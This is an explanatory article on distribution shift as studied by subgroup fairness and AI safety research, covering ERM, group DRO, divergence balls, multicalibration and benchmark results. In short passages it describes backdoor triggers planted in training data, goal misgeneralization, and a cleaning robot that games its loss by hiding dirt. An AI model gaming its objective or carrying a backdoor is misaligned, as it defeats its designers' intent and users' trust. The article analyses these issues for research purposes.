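# Robustness to distribution shift in subgroup fairness research and AI safety research

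## What distribution shift means to fairness research and to AI safety research

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a speech recognizer trained mostly on native speakers may be used by people with many accents, or a diagnostic model built in one hospital may be used in another. Fairness researchers study the resulting errors because they can fall on particular demographic groups. AI safety researchers study them because a system may fail, or may competently do the wrong thing, in situations that its training did not cover. The two fields share much of their mathematics, but Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, describes unfairness toward protected groups, reliance on misleading patterns and poor performance on minorities as problems that distinct research communities typically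 study in isolation.

### Training, average error and the kinds of shift

Training data are examples with known answers, such as emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The training procedure compares the model's answers with the known ones, scores how bad each answer is (the loss), and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Researchers call this standard method empirical risk minimization, or ERM. In statistics, "risk" is the expected loss over the whole population that the model will serve. Nobody can collect data on that whole population, so researchers use the average loss over the training data, the "empirical" risk, as an estimate, which is good only to the extent that the training data resemble the population.

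Sometimes the training data poorly resemble the data a model will be used on. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of a widely read online textbook, describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from sick patients but found healthy men harder to recruit, so it asked university students to donate. A classifier could have told the two groups' samples apart almost perfectly, because the students and the patients differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Those differences would be of little use in a clinic, where both the healthy and the sick are older men.

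No training method can prepare a model for every possible shift. The same chapter gives the example of a world where, from tomorrow, all cats are called dogs and all dogs are called cats, while photographs of them stay the same. Nothing in the photographs would reveal the change. Researchers therefore start by assuming that something stays fixed, and they name each kind of shift by what they assume that is.

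In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer does not. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter whose users start receiving much longer emails, while what makes an email spam stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a drastic example, in which the training set consists of photographs of cats and dogs and the test set consists of cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but a model trained only on photographs may have learned to recognize cats in a way that does not work on cartoons.

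In subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *distribution shift* give the example of a collection of pets that goes from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs and 10% cats. The groups can also be demographic, as when a bank with mostly young customers buys a bank with mostly old customers.

Domain generalization is the task of performing well on data from sources that were absent from training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test data sets, includes a typical example, in which a model learns from patients in a few hospitals and then has to serve patients in others.

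Developers can easily correct for subpopulation shift by reweighting the training data if they know the new proportions. If a group that supplied 10% of the training data will make up 50% of the users, they can give each of its examples a weight of five (0.5 divided by 0.1), weight the other examples by the same ratio of new share to old, and minimize the weighted average loss. Reweighting can't help with a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data, because there are no examples to weight.

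The categories also overlap. A change in group proportions may also be a covariate shift, depending on how the groups differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the groups have different inputs but the same relation between input and outcome. For example, one group may have more smokers, but smoking carries the same risk in both. A change in proportions then changes only the inputs, which is a covariate shift. In the second, the relation itself differs, so the same symptom may point to one disease in one group and a different disease in the other. A change in proportions then also changes the average relation between input and outcome, and a model that cannot tell the groups apart has no single correct relation to learn.

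### A two-group example

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the training data and group B 10%, and developers must choose between two models. Model 1 errs on 2% of group A cases and 40% of group B cases. Model 2 errs on 6% and 12%, respectively. The table gives each model's average error for three possible shares of cases from group B.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Average, B at 10% | Average, B at 12.5% | Average, B at 50% |
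|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 6.75% | 21% |
| Model 2 | 6% | 12% | 6.6% | 6.75% | 9% |

ERM selects model 1 because it has the lower average error in the 10% column. If *b* is the share of users in group B, a model's average error is its error on A plus *b* times the difference between its errors on B and on A. In percentage points, this is 2 + 38*b* for model 1 and 6 + 6*b* for model 2, and the two are equal at *b* = 0.125. When group B exceeds 12.5% of users, model 2 makes fewer errors overall. When the groups are equal in size, model 1 makes more than twice as many errors as model 2.

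The 38 in the first formula is the gap in error between the two groups, which a fairness researcher would measure to see whether the model is unfair. It is also the rate at which the average error rises as group B grows, which an engineer would measure to see whether the model is fragile in deployment.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, state the general rule. For a fixed model and two groups, the change in average error equals the change in the worse-served group's share multiplied by the gap in error between the groups. When group B's share rises from 10% to 50%, average error therefore rises by 0.4 × 38 = 15.2 points for model 1 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points for model 2. With more than two groups, average error can change by at most the total share that has moved between groups multiplied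 by the gap in error between the best-served and worst-served groups.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, go further and define fairness itself as stability when the mix of groups changes. One case they cover is demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. If a model gives a favourable prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the population moves from all of the first group to all of the second. This largest possible change, 40 points, equals the gap between the groups, which demographic parity requires to be zero. Their result concerns rates of favourable predictions rather than errors, but the algebra is the same as in the table.

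This equivalence has limits. A model that errs on 40% of cases in every group has no gap, and its average error stays the same under any change of proportions, but it is still a bad model. A shift in proportions can also lower the average error. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services whose badly served users leave, so that the next round of training data contains even fewer of them. If group B shrinks in this way from 10% of users to 2%, model 1's average error falls from 5.8% to about 2.8%, but only because fewer of the users it serves badly remain.

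Training can produce something like model 1 partly because of sample size. Moritz Hardt points out in his essay *How big data is unfair* that there is by definition proportionately less data about minorities, so models of them tend to be worse unless what holds for the majority carries over. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the problem to minimizing average loss. A small group contributes little to the average, so training can neglect that group without raising the average much. They call the resulting combination of high overall accuracy and low minority accuracy "representation disparity", and they define unfairness this way.

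Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in training but not in use. In their setting, a cue always agrees with the right answer in the majority group and always contradicts it in the minority. When a model is trained to minimize average error, the minority's excess error never falls as the majority's share of the training data grows. They also ran simulations with TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. When majority groups made up 90% of the training data and the test groups were equal in size, accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups. Accuracy on the group where the model did worst was about 31%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing on a question with two answers. Much of the research on subpopulation shift tries to raise this worst-group accuracy.

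### What each field fears

Fairness research studies whether a model treats people in different groups acceptably. The part that matters most for distribution shift is subgroup fairness, which concerns whether a model performs acceptably for each demographic group, including intersections of groups such as older women. In this setting, group B consists of people. Among 1,000 users in the original proportions, model 1 makes 18 errors on the 900 in group A and 40 on the 100 in group B, while model 2 makes 54 and 12. Choosing model 2 spares group B 28 errors but adds 36 for group A, and a fairness researcher may well think this worthwhile even if the proportions never change.

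AI safety research studies how AI systems can do unintended harm, including catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates distribution shift with a cleaning robot whose office habits might be dangerous on a factory floor. Here group B is a set of situations, often very rare ones, and need not correspond to any particular people. Counting errors is a poor way to compare models if a single error can be irreversible. Suppose that situations of type B come up once in a thousand cases. Model 1 then has a clearly lower average error, but model 2 is still the better choice if an error in B does more than about 143 times the damage of an error in A. Safety researchers also worry about goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

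The two fields can agree on the figures in the table but use them for different purposes. The fairness argument for model 2 depends on a view about how errors should be distributed among people, and it holds even without a distribution shift. The safety argument applies even when the groups aren't demographic, as long as the system might encounter more of B than it did in training or errors on B might cause the serious damage.

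Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, say that safety researchers frame the problem as one of control, while researchers in AI ethics, the wider field that includes fairness research, frame it as one of justice. They say safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that carry old inequities forward. In the table's example, a researcher taking the first view would fault the decision to minimize the average. One taking the second would also ask how group B came to supply a tenth of the data, and whether anyone consulted its members. These are generalizations about whole fields, and many individual researchers fit neither.

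### What would count as a joint agenda

A joint agenda is a set of problems that both fields name as their own and pursue with shared benchmarks, venues, funding or authors. Shared subject matter alone is not enough, because the fields already have it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) find safety papers on how performance degrades under data shift and ethics papers on how data shift affects fairness. Shared venues alone are not enough either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a "compartmentalized coexistence" in which groups attend the same conferences or standards meetings but talk past one another.

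What they call critical bridging comes closer. It includes a shared definition of the problem and joint institutional work, such as evaluations or standards that people from both sides design together. A safety paper doesn't qualify just by borrowing a training method from fairness research, nor does a fairness paper just by mentioning safety in its introduction. A test of performance on rare groups would qualify if fairness researchers accepted it as a measure of unequal treatment, safety researchers accepted it as a measure of dangerous behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and both kept publishing results on it, since a single paper would only be a start.

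There are six candidate explanations for the absence of an agenda of this kind, and more than one may be true.

- The shared formula is too thin: it says how errors average over groups, and leaves open which groups and which errors matter.
- The fields study different failures, unequal treatment of people in one and loss of control over a system in the other.
- The methods disappointed, so that neither field had a success on which to build.
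- Institutions kept people apart, through separate conferences, funders and training.
- General machine learning took the subject over, with benchmarks such as WILDS that deal mostly in things like wildlife photographs, molecules and computer code.
- Joint work exists under other names, "sociotechnical safety" among them.

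## What the shared mathematics says and where it stops

In the two-group example, developers could see that model 2 was the more cautious choice without knowing group B's future share. They only had to compare the models at the worst possible share. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) makes a training method out of this comparison. Developers first choose a set of distributions that the model might meet in use. For each candidate model, they find the highest expected loss that any distribution in the set would produce. Then they choose the model for which this highest loss is lowest. If *L*(*θ*, *Q*) stands for the expected loss of model *θ* on data from distribution *Q*, and *U* for the set, DRO looks for

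the *θ* that minimizes [ the maximum, over all *Q* in *U*, of *L*(*θ*, *Q*) ].

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game. A learner picks a model, knowing that an imaginary adversary will then choose the worst distribution in the set for that model. If the set contains only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice, and DRO is the same as ERM. Much of the mathematics common to fairness and safety research is this one objective applied to different sets.

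### Three ways to fill the set

In group DRO, the set consists of all mixtures of named groups. The expected loss on a mixture is the average of the groups' losses, weighted by each group's share. A weighted average is highest when the largest value has all the weight, so the worst mixture is the single group with the highest loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point using linear programming: the loss is linear in the shares, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible shares, where one group has all the weight.

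In the two-group example, the worst mixture for either model is a population made up entirely of group B. Model 1 then errs on 40% of cases and model 2 on 12%, so group DRO selects model 2. It would do so even if B supplied only one training case in a million. That is attractive if an error in B would be irreversible, but wasteful if B is rare and errors in it are harmless. The choice does depend on allowing every mixture. If developers were sure that group B would never exceed 12% of users and excluded mixtures above that limit, model 1's worst error would be 6.56% and model 2's 6.72%, and DRO would select model 1.

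The groups need not be demographic. Sagawa and colleagues applied the same objective to photographs of water birds in front of land, blond men in a collection of celebrity portraits, and pairs of sentences containing words like "never". The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for later inputs. A large neural network can fit its training examples almost perfectly. The average loss and the worst group's loss are then both close to zero, so a model that is nearly optimal for ERM is also nearly optimal for group DRO. Group DRO reliably beat ERM only after Sagawa and colleagues stopped their networks from fitting the training data so closely.

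Without group labels, developers can use a divergence ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The adversary may give some training examples more weight and others less, as long as the total change stays within that distance. Any group in the training data can be represented by putting all the weight on its members. A large enough ball therefore contains the distribution of every group above a certain size, including groups nobody has identified.

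In the third kind of set, the weights stay fixed and the inputs change. The adversary may alter each input by a small amount, for instance by adjusting every pixel of a photograph. Since the adversary can treat each example separately, the worst expected loss is the average of each example's worst loss. Minimizing this average is adversarial training, a standard defence in research on adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. Hu and colleagues mention both kinds of ball in one sentence, one as protection against altered inputs and the other against reweighted data. Neither protection implies the other. Adversarial training still averages over the groups in their training proportions, so a group with a tenth of the data still gets a tenth of the weight.

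### Groups that nobody has named

Online services often don't know which demographic groups their users belong to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore assume that every user belongs to a group, but that the developers don't know which users are in which group or how many groups there are. They want to keep the worst-served group's loss low through many rounds of retraining.

They take this aim from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle favours the arrangement under which the worst-off group does best. If accuracy is a resource that developers distribute among users, minimizing the highest group loss applies this principle. Rawls also argued that such arrangements last because the worst-off have reason to accept them. This applies literally to an online service, where badly served users can leave.

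In their model of this process, the number of users from a group in the next round equals the current number times the fraction who stay, plus newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the group's loss rises. If users leave in proportion to the errors they suffer and there are no newcomers, then with model 1, 882 of the 900 users in group A stay, but only 60 of the 100 in group B, so B's share falls from 10% to 6.4% in one round. With model 2, 846 users in A and 88 in B stay, so B's share falls only to 9.4%.

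Groups that start out equal can also become unequal. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a service that must return the same number to everyone, when half of its users want −1 and half want +1. ERM with squared loss returns the average, 0, which serves both halves equally well. If a few more people who want +1 happen to join, the average rises, some of those who want −1 leave, and the average rises again. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, for one plausible departure rate, any disturbance eventually leaves the groups unequal. In a simulated classification task that began with 1,000 users in each of two groups, nearly all of one group had left after 500 rounds under ERM. DRO kept accuracy for that group at about 80%.

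The DRO method in these experiments uses a chi-squared ball, which is the set of distributions within a fixed chi-squared distance of the training data. To calculate a distribution's distance, one divides each data point's new weight by its old weight, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the training data. If the ball is large enough to contain a group's distribution, the worst loss in the ball is at least as high as that group's loss. Keeping the worst loss low therefore protects the group, and developers need to know only a lower limit on the smallest group's share. In training, the method amounts to using a modified loss function that ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess of every example above it.

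Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that the protection can last. If the worst group's loss stays below a certain level, the group's share stays above the assumed minimum, so the same ball still covers the group in the next round. They concede that this condition is hard to check in practice.

Their main experiment tested an autocomplete system. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, with varying proportions of African-American English and Standard American English, using either ERM or DRO. Paid workers then retyped tweets in one of the two dialects with the system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would use such a system again. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user population would change. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the proportion who would stay from 0.7 to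 0.85, with a slight loss for Standard American English.

The ratings came from real people, but nobody abandoned a service, and workers were assigned a dialect whether or not they spoke it. The experiment is decent evidence that DRO can improve a product for a group it has no label for, but weaker evidence about the loop. The work was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also been a major funder of AI safety research, so this fairness research had at least a financial link to AI safety.

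### What a large ball costs

If no data point could belong to more than one group, a group with share *α* of the training data has a chi-squared distance of 1/*α* − 1 from the training distribution. This distance is the average of (*w* − 1)² over the training data, where *w* is a point's weight in the group's own distribution divided by its weight in the training data. For a group with a tenth of the data, *w* is 10 for the group's points and 0 for all others, so the distance is 0.1 × (10 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 1)² = 9.

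Hashimoto and colleagues instead use a radius of (1/*α* − 1)², which is 81 for this group. This is larger than necessary because they count every data point in their proof as if it contributed 81, although nine tenths of them contribute only 1. A radius of 9 would also cover groups that overlap with others, because overlap brings a group's distribution closer to the training data.

The drawback of the larger radius is that the ball contains much smaller slices of the data. A radius of 9 admits any slice that makes up at least a tenth of the training data, and a radius of 81 admits any slice of at least 1/82, or about 1.2%. Out of 1,000 users, the adversary can then build the worst population from about a dozen people instead of 100. They may be the unluckiest members of a group that the model serves well, or examples with wrong labels. Training then works to reduce the loss on these examples,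 and the resulting upper bound on the worst group's loss becomes too high to be informative. An attacker could also plant examples with a high loss, which the method cannot distinguish from a neglected minority. As Hashimoto and colleagues point out, classical robust statistics does the reverse and discards such outliers.

How much this matters depends on how losses vary within groups. Suppose that under model 1 everyone in group B has a loss of 0.40 and everyone in group A has a loss of 0.02, while under model 2 the losses are 0.12 for B and 0.06 for A. The worst population then consists of group B alone at either radius, so DRO selects model 2 and the larger ball does not change the result.

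Error counts are the opposite extreme, because each case is either right or wrong. The adversary puts as much weight on misclassified people as the radius allows, whatever their group. Hu and colleagues prove that DRO over such a ball then ranks models in the same order as average error, except that models whose worst case reaches 100% tie. For a model with average error *p* and a chi-squared ball of radius *r*, the worst case is *p* + √(*r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)), capped at 100%. The table applies this formula to the two models.

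| | Average error | Error on worst group | Worst case, radius 9 | Worst case, radius 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.8% | 40% | 76% | 100% |
| Model 2 | 6.6% | 12% | 81% | 100% |

At radius 9, DRO selects model 1, as ERM did, although model 1 is far worse for group B. At radius 81, it scores the models equally. Choosing the radius more precisely would therefore not have solved the problem.

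Training normally uses graded losses rather than error counts, but Hu and colleagues show that for common graded losses in classification, DRO over a ball behaves like ERM with a steeper loss function. Its target is still the classifier that is best on the training distribution, and it becomes more sensitive to outliers. This doesn't contradict the autocomplete result, because predicting words means assigning good probabilities and the users judged how helpful the suggestions were. But it suggests that the method will help less where a decision is simply right or wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

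Hu and colleagues propose building assumptions about the structure of the shift into the uncertainty set, and Sagawa and colleagues cite them as a source of the group DRO setting. However, group DRO uses group labels, which Hashimoto and colleagues had to do without.

### Multicalibration and covariate shift

Another line of fairness research came to distribution shift through probability forecasts. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people to whom it assigns a 30% chance of some outcome have that outcome. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a predictor can be calibrated for a protected group and still treat many of its members badly. Suppose half of a group has a 50% chance of repaying a loan and the other half has a 10% chance. A bank that assigns all of them a 30% chance is calibrated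 for the group as a whole, but it turns away the more reliable half along with the rest.

Their solution, multicalibration, requires the predictor to be calibrated, up to a small error *α*, within every subgroup in a large collection. The collection might contain every subgroup that can be defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree. Subgroups may overlap, and their definitions need not mention race or gender. The training algorithm looks for a subgroup where the average outcome among people with a given prediction differs from that prediction. It corrects the predictions there and repeats until it finds no difference larger than *α*.

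This also helps when the population changes. If the bank opens a branch where nearly all members of the group come from the more reliable half, a forecast of 0.3 will be too low on average there. A predictor that is right on average in each half will be right on average for any mixture of the two.

*Universal adaptability* (2022), by Kim, Kern and colleagues, turns this observation into a theorem. In its setting, a researcher has outcome data from a source population, such as one hospital's patients, and wants to estimate the average outcome in a target population. The usual method estimates how likely each kind of person is to belong to the source rather than the target (the propensity score) and reweights the source data accordingly, which requires a new estimate for every new target. The paper shows that a single multicalibrated predictor can do nearly as well for many targets at once.

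The argument treats both a subgroup and a new population as ways of weighting the people one already has data on. It assumes covariate shift, which means that the relation between a person's characteristics *x* and the outcome *y* is the same in the source and the target. The target then differs from the source only by a weight *w*(*x*), which is high for kinds of people who are more common in the target. In the form of multicalibration that the theorem uses, the average of *c*(*x*) × (*y* − *p*(*x*)) over the source must lie within *α* of zero for every function *c* in some collection, where *p*(*x*) is the prediction. If *c* is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, this is a fairness requirement that the predictions not be too high or too low for that subgroup on average. If *c* is the weight *w*, the average over the source becomes an average over the target, so the mean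 prediction in the target must be within *α* of the true mean.

If the collection contains only an approximation to *w*, the theorem adds a term for the approximation error. Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys, using 20,050 adults from one to estimate 15-year mortality in the other. Black respondents made up 27% of the first survey and 11% of the second, and the first also had about twice the share of people aged 75 or over. Mortality was 27.7% in the first and 17.6% in the second, so using the first survey's rate as the estimate for the second would have given an error of 10.1 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points for the multicalibrated predictor, 1.1 for the same type of predictor without multicalibration, and 2.4 for the standard propensity method.

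The results for individual groups were more mixed. For people aged 18 to 24, the multicalibrated predictor was off by 1.8 points when the true rate was only 2.2%, while the propensity method was almost exactly right. In a second experiment, on voter turnout, a version of the method that used decision trees to find subgroups had large errors when the artificial shift followed a smooth formula, because its collection contained nothing close enough to the right weights. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) extends the theorem to weaker assumptions, but the guarantee is still only as good as the learned collection's approximation of the actual shift.

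Ye and Li's simulations also complicate the claim by Kim and colleagues that multicalibration involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The claim holds in principle, because perfect predictions would be multicalibrated. In the simulations, however, dividing the data into many small cells improved calibration but slightly raised overall error compared with training for accuracy alone. When data are limited, each small cell provides little evidence on which to base a correction.

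This is the most exact link between fairness and distribution shift considered so far, since the same inequality expresses both guarantees. But the inequality concerns only the average outcome in a population, so overestimates for some people can cancel underestimates for others. It also fails if the relation between characteristics and outcome changes.

### Definitions that convert into one another

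In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) look systematically for connections of this kind. They define AI safety more broadly than usual in some ways and more narrowly in others. Their four categories are security, fairness, trustworthiness and democracy, where democracy means that researchers without large computing resources can still take part in AI research. Catastrophic harm is not a category, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is one component of trustworthiness.

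Some of the connections hold in only one direction, with methods for handling a shift also serving a safety goal. Others are reductions, in which each problem can be restated as the other, so methods for one can be applied to the other. One of the clearest reductions links covariate shift to data pruning, which is training on a small, well-chosen part of a data set to save computation. The part that is kept corresponds to the training distribution, and the full data set corresponds to the distribution in use.

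Backdoor attacks also reduce to spurious correlations, ones that someone creates on purpose. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training examples so that the model learns to associate it with a label the attacker chose. The trigger predicts that label perfectly in the poisoned data and is unrelated to the correct label in clean data. Even so, Liu and colleagues report that research on backdoors and research on spurious correlations remain largely separate, with only a few papers connecting them, so an exact correspondence was evidently not enough to bring even these two technical fields together.

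Several conditions used in domain generalization become fairness criteria when environments, such as hospitals, are replaced by protected groups. Many domain generalization methods look for features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every environment. For groups, this means that a given score must correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group. Requiring the model's outputs to have the same distribution in every environment becomes demographic parity. Requiring this only among cases with the same correct answer becomes equalized odds, under which people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a favourable prediction whatever their group.

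These substitutions are valid, but the two fields want the invariance for different reasons, and a method can achieve one goal and fail at the other. Domain generalization researchers equalize a model's behaviour across, say, ten hospitals in the hope that it will work in an eleventh. Fairness researchers usually have data on all the groups in question and want equality among them for its own sake.

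The connection to alignment is looser. Liu and colleagues use the term inner alignment for the match between the training objective and the objective the system learns. A model trained to predict the right answer from the whole input may instead learn to predict it from a spurious cue. When the cue stops working, following the learned objective no longer gives the answers that the training objective calls for. Their example is a driving agent that has seen traffic jams only in daylight and so learns to associate jams with light.

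This is a reasonable description of a classifier that relies on a shortcut. It is much less clear that a capable agent's goals are shortcuts of this kind, and the definitions cannot settle that. Liu and colleagues mostly leave applying the methods to such agents for future work. They also define outer alignment, the match between the training objective and human values, but don't connect any type of distribution shift to it.

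### Where the analogy stops

A model can have a low loss on the worst-off group and still be unfair by some of the definitions researchers use. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each include 50 who are qualified, and a model makes 10 errors in each group. In group A it rejects 10 qualified people, and in group B it accepts 10 unqualified ones. The error rate is 10% in both groups, and so is the worst-group error. But the model accepts 40 people from A and 60 from B, which violates demographic parity, and it accepts 80% of the qualified people in A and all of them in B, which violates equalized odds. Conversely, tossing a coin for every applicant satisfies both criteria on average, but has an error rate of 50% in each group.

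The criteria also conflict with one another. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine ten days of forecasts for two cities, with an 80% chance of rain every day in one and 20% in the other. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they violate equalized odds because, on the days that stayed dry, they had given the first city a much higher chance of rain. Except in special cases, no predictor can be calibrated for each group and also treat people with the same outcome alike across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose to strengthen calibration, and argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. People who care more about treating equally deserving people equally will not consider a multicalibrated model fair, however well it handles covariate shift.

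Lowering the maximum error also doesn't make the groups' errors equal. Model 2 reduces group B's error from 40% to 12% but leaves a gap of six points. A third model with 1% error on group A and 12% on group B would have a gap of 11 points, yet it would score the same as model 2 under group DRO, which counts only the worst group's error. Developers could satisfy a requirement of equal error by raising group A's error from 6% to 12%, which harms one group and helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. Group DRO doesn't require it, but doesn't penalize it either, because the worst-group error stays at 12%. To prevent it, developers would have to add a rule, such as choosing the model with the lower average error in case of a tie.

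A more serious limit for safety research is that group DRO and divergence balls, like ordinary reweighting, cannot represent a situation that is absent from the training data, such as the factory floor for the cleaning robot. Suppose a situation C never occurred in training and model 2 would fail in it nine times out of ten. The model's worst error under group DRO is still 12%. A larger chi-squared ball does not help, because any distribution that gives weight to C is infinitely far from the training data.

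A ball that allows inputs to move can include inputs outside the training data, but it assumes that the correct answer stays the same as an input moves. This holds for slight changes to the pixels of a photograph, but larger changes can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. When an input belongs to a category that training left out, such as a monkey shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, the methods that Liu and colleagues describe try to recognize that it is unfamiliar and decline to classify it, which is a different task from performing well in the worst case.

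All versions of DRO also vary the data while keeping the loss function fixed, so they do not correct mistakes in the loss function. If a cleaning robot's loss measures only visible dirt, sweeping the dirt under a carpet gives a loss of zero on every floor in the set, including the worst case. Fairness research has the same problem with recorded outcomes. A multicalibrated model trained on past promotions can still reproduce the decisions of managers who unfairly passed over some employees. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say explicitly that multicalibration addresses only the discrimination that learning adds, and takes the bias in the data as given. A mild case appeared in the autocomplete experiment, where users of the minority dialect ended up more satisfied than the majority. Hashimoto and colleagues suspect that the loss function did not fully capture how much people valued help with slang.

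Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the loss function is right. Two agents may behave identically in every training situation, one because it pursues the intended goal and the other because it pursues a goal that coincides with it there. Their losses are equal on each training example, and therefore under every reweighting, so DRO cannot distinguish the agents, whatever groups or radius developers choose. If even a few training examples separated the two goals, developers could make those examples a group, and the second agent would have the higher worst-group loss. But someone would first have to suspect that the goals could differ, and then find or create such examples.

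## Benchmark experiments on group performance and unseen domains

Sagawa and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, so a model can get most answers right by looking at either the bird or the background. Only a few training examples have a bird and background that don't match, and these are the only ones where the two methods give different answers.

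Each combination of a label (the kind of bird) and a spurious attribute (the background) is a group, so there are four. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits, the label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. About 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 portraits. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence contains a word like "never", the answer is "contradiction" 76% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise.

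Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on each task, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. On Waterbirds, the model trained with ERM classified 97.3% of new images correctly on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, so the model did worse than random guessing on the worst group.

### Why a perfect fit defeats group DRO

On CelebA, group DRO scored 41.1%, the same as ERM, even though it targets the worst group directly. The ERM network already classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, so group DRO had almost no training loss left to reduce. The problem was the difference in accuracy between groups on new images, which the training loss does not measure.

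A network can correctly classify all 56 training images of waterbirds on land by memorizing them, and still misclassify a new one. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an artificial task. Each example has an easily learned misleading cue, a reliable cue that is harder to learn, and 1,200 columns of random noise. The ERM model used the misleading cue to classify the majority and the noise to classify the minority. The noise identifies each training example but carries no information about new ones.

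The argument about a perfect fit does not fully hold. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% without any extra measures, presumably because the loss never quite reaches zero and the method changes the path training takes toward it. But larger and more consistent gains required regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried a much stronger penalty on large weights in the network and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data.

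With either a stronger penalty or early stopping, a network can no longer fit every training example, so the objective determines which examples it fits poorly. With the stronger penalty on Waterbirds, ERM fit the minority poorly, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones. Group DRO reached 97.5% on the training images and 84.6% on new ones. With early stopping, its worst-group accuracy was 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, and it lowered average accuracy by at most about three points.

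Comparing these scores with those of ERM under the same regularization overstates group DRO's advantage, because regularization lowered ERM's scores. On Waterbirds with early stopping, ERM scored only 6.7%. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which each method used its best settings, and included a much simpler method that draws training examples from every group equally often.

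| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling alone achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement. Part of group DRO's remaining lead on Waterbirds came from an adjustment that adds a term proportional to 1/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training puts more emphasis on the group that is easiest to memorize. MultiNLI was the only task where minimizing the worst group's loss provided a benefit that equal sampling could not.

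### Shifts from real applications

A method that works on an artificial data set, such as one of birds pasted onto backgrounds, may fail elsewhere. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently harmed it on satellite images. They worked with specialists from the relevant fields to assemble WILDS, a benchmark of ten data sets. Five test domain generalization, using wildlife photographs from new cameras, tumour images from a new hospital, cell images from new laboratory batches, molecules with new structures and wheat fields in new countries. CivilComments tests subpopulation shift. The other four combine both kinds of shift and cover land use, poverty, product reviews and computer code.

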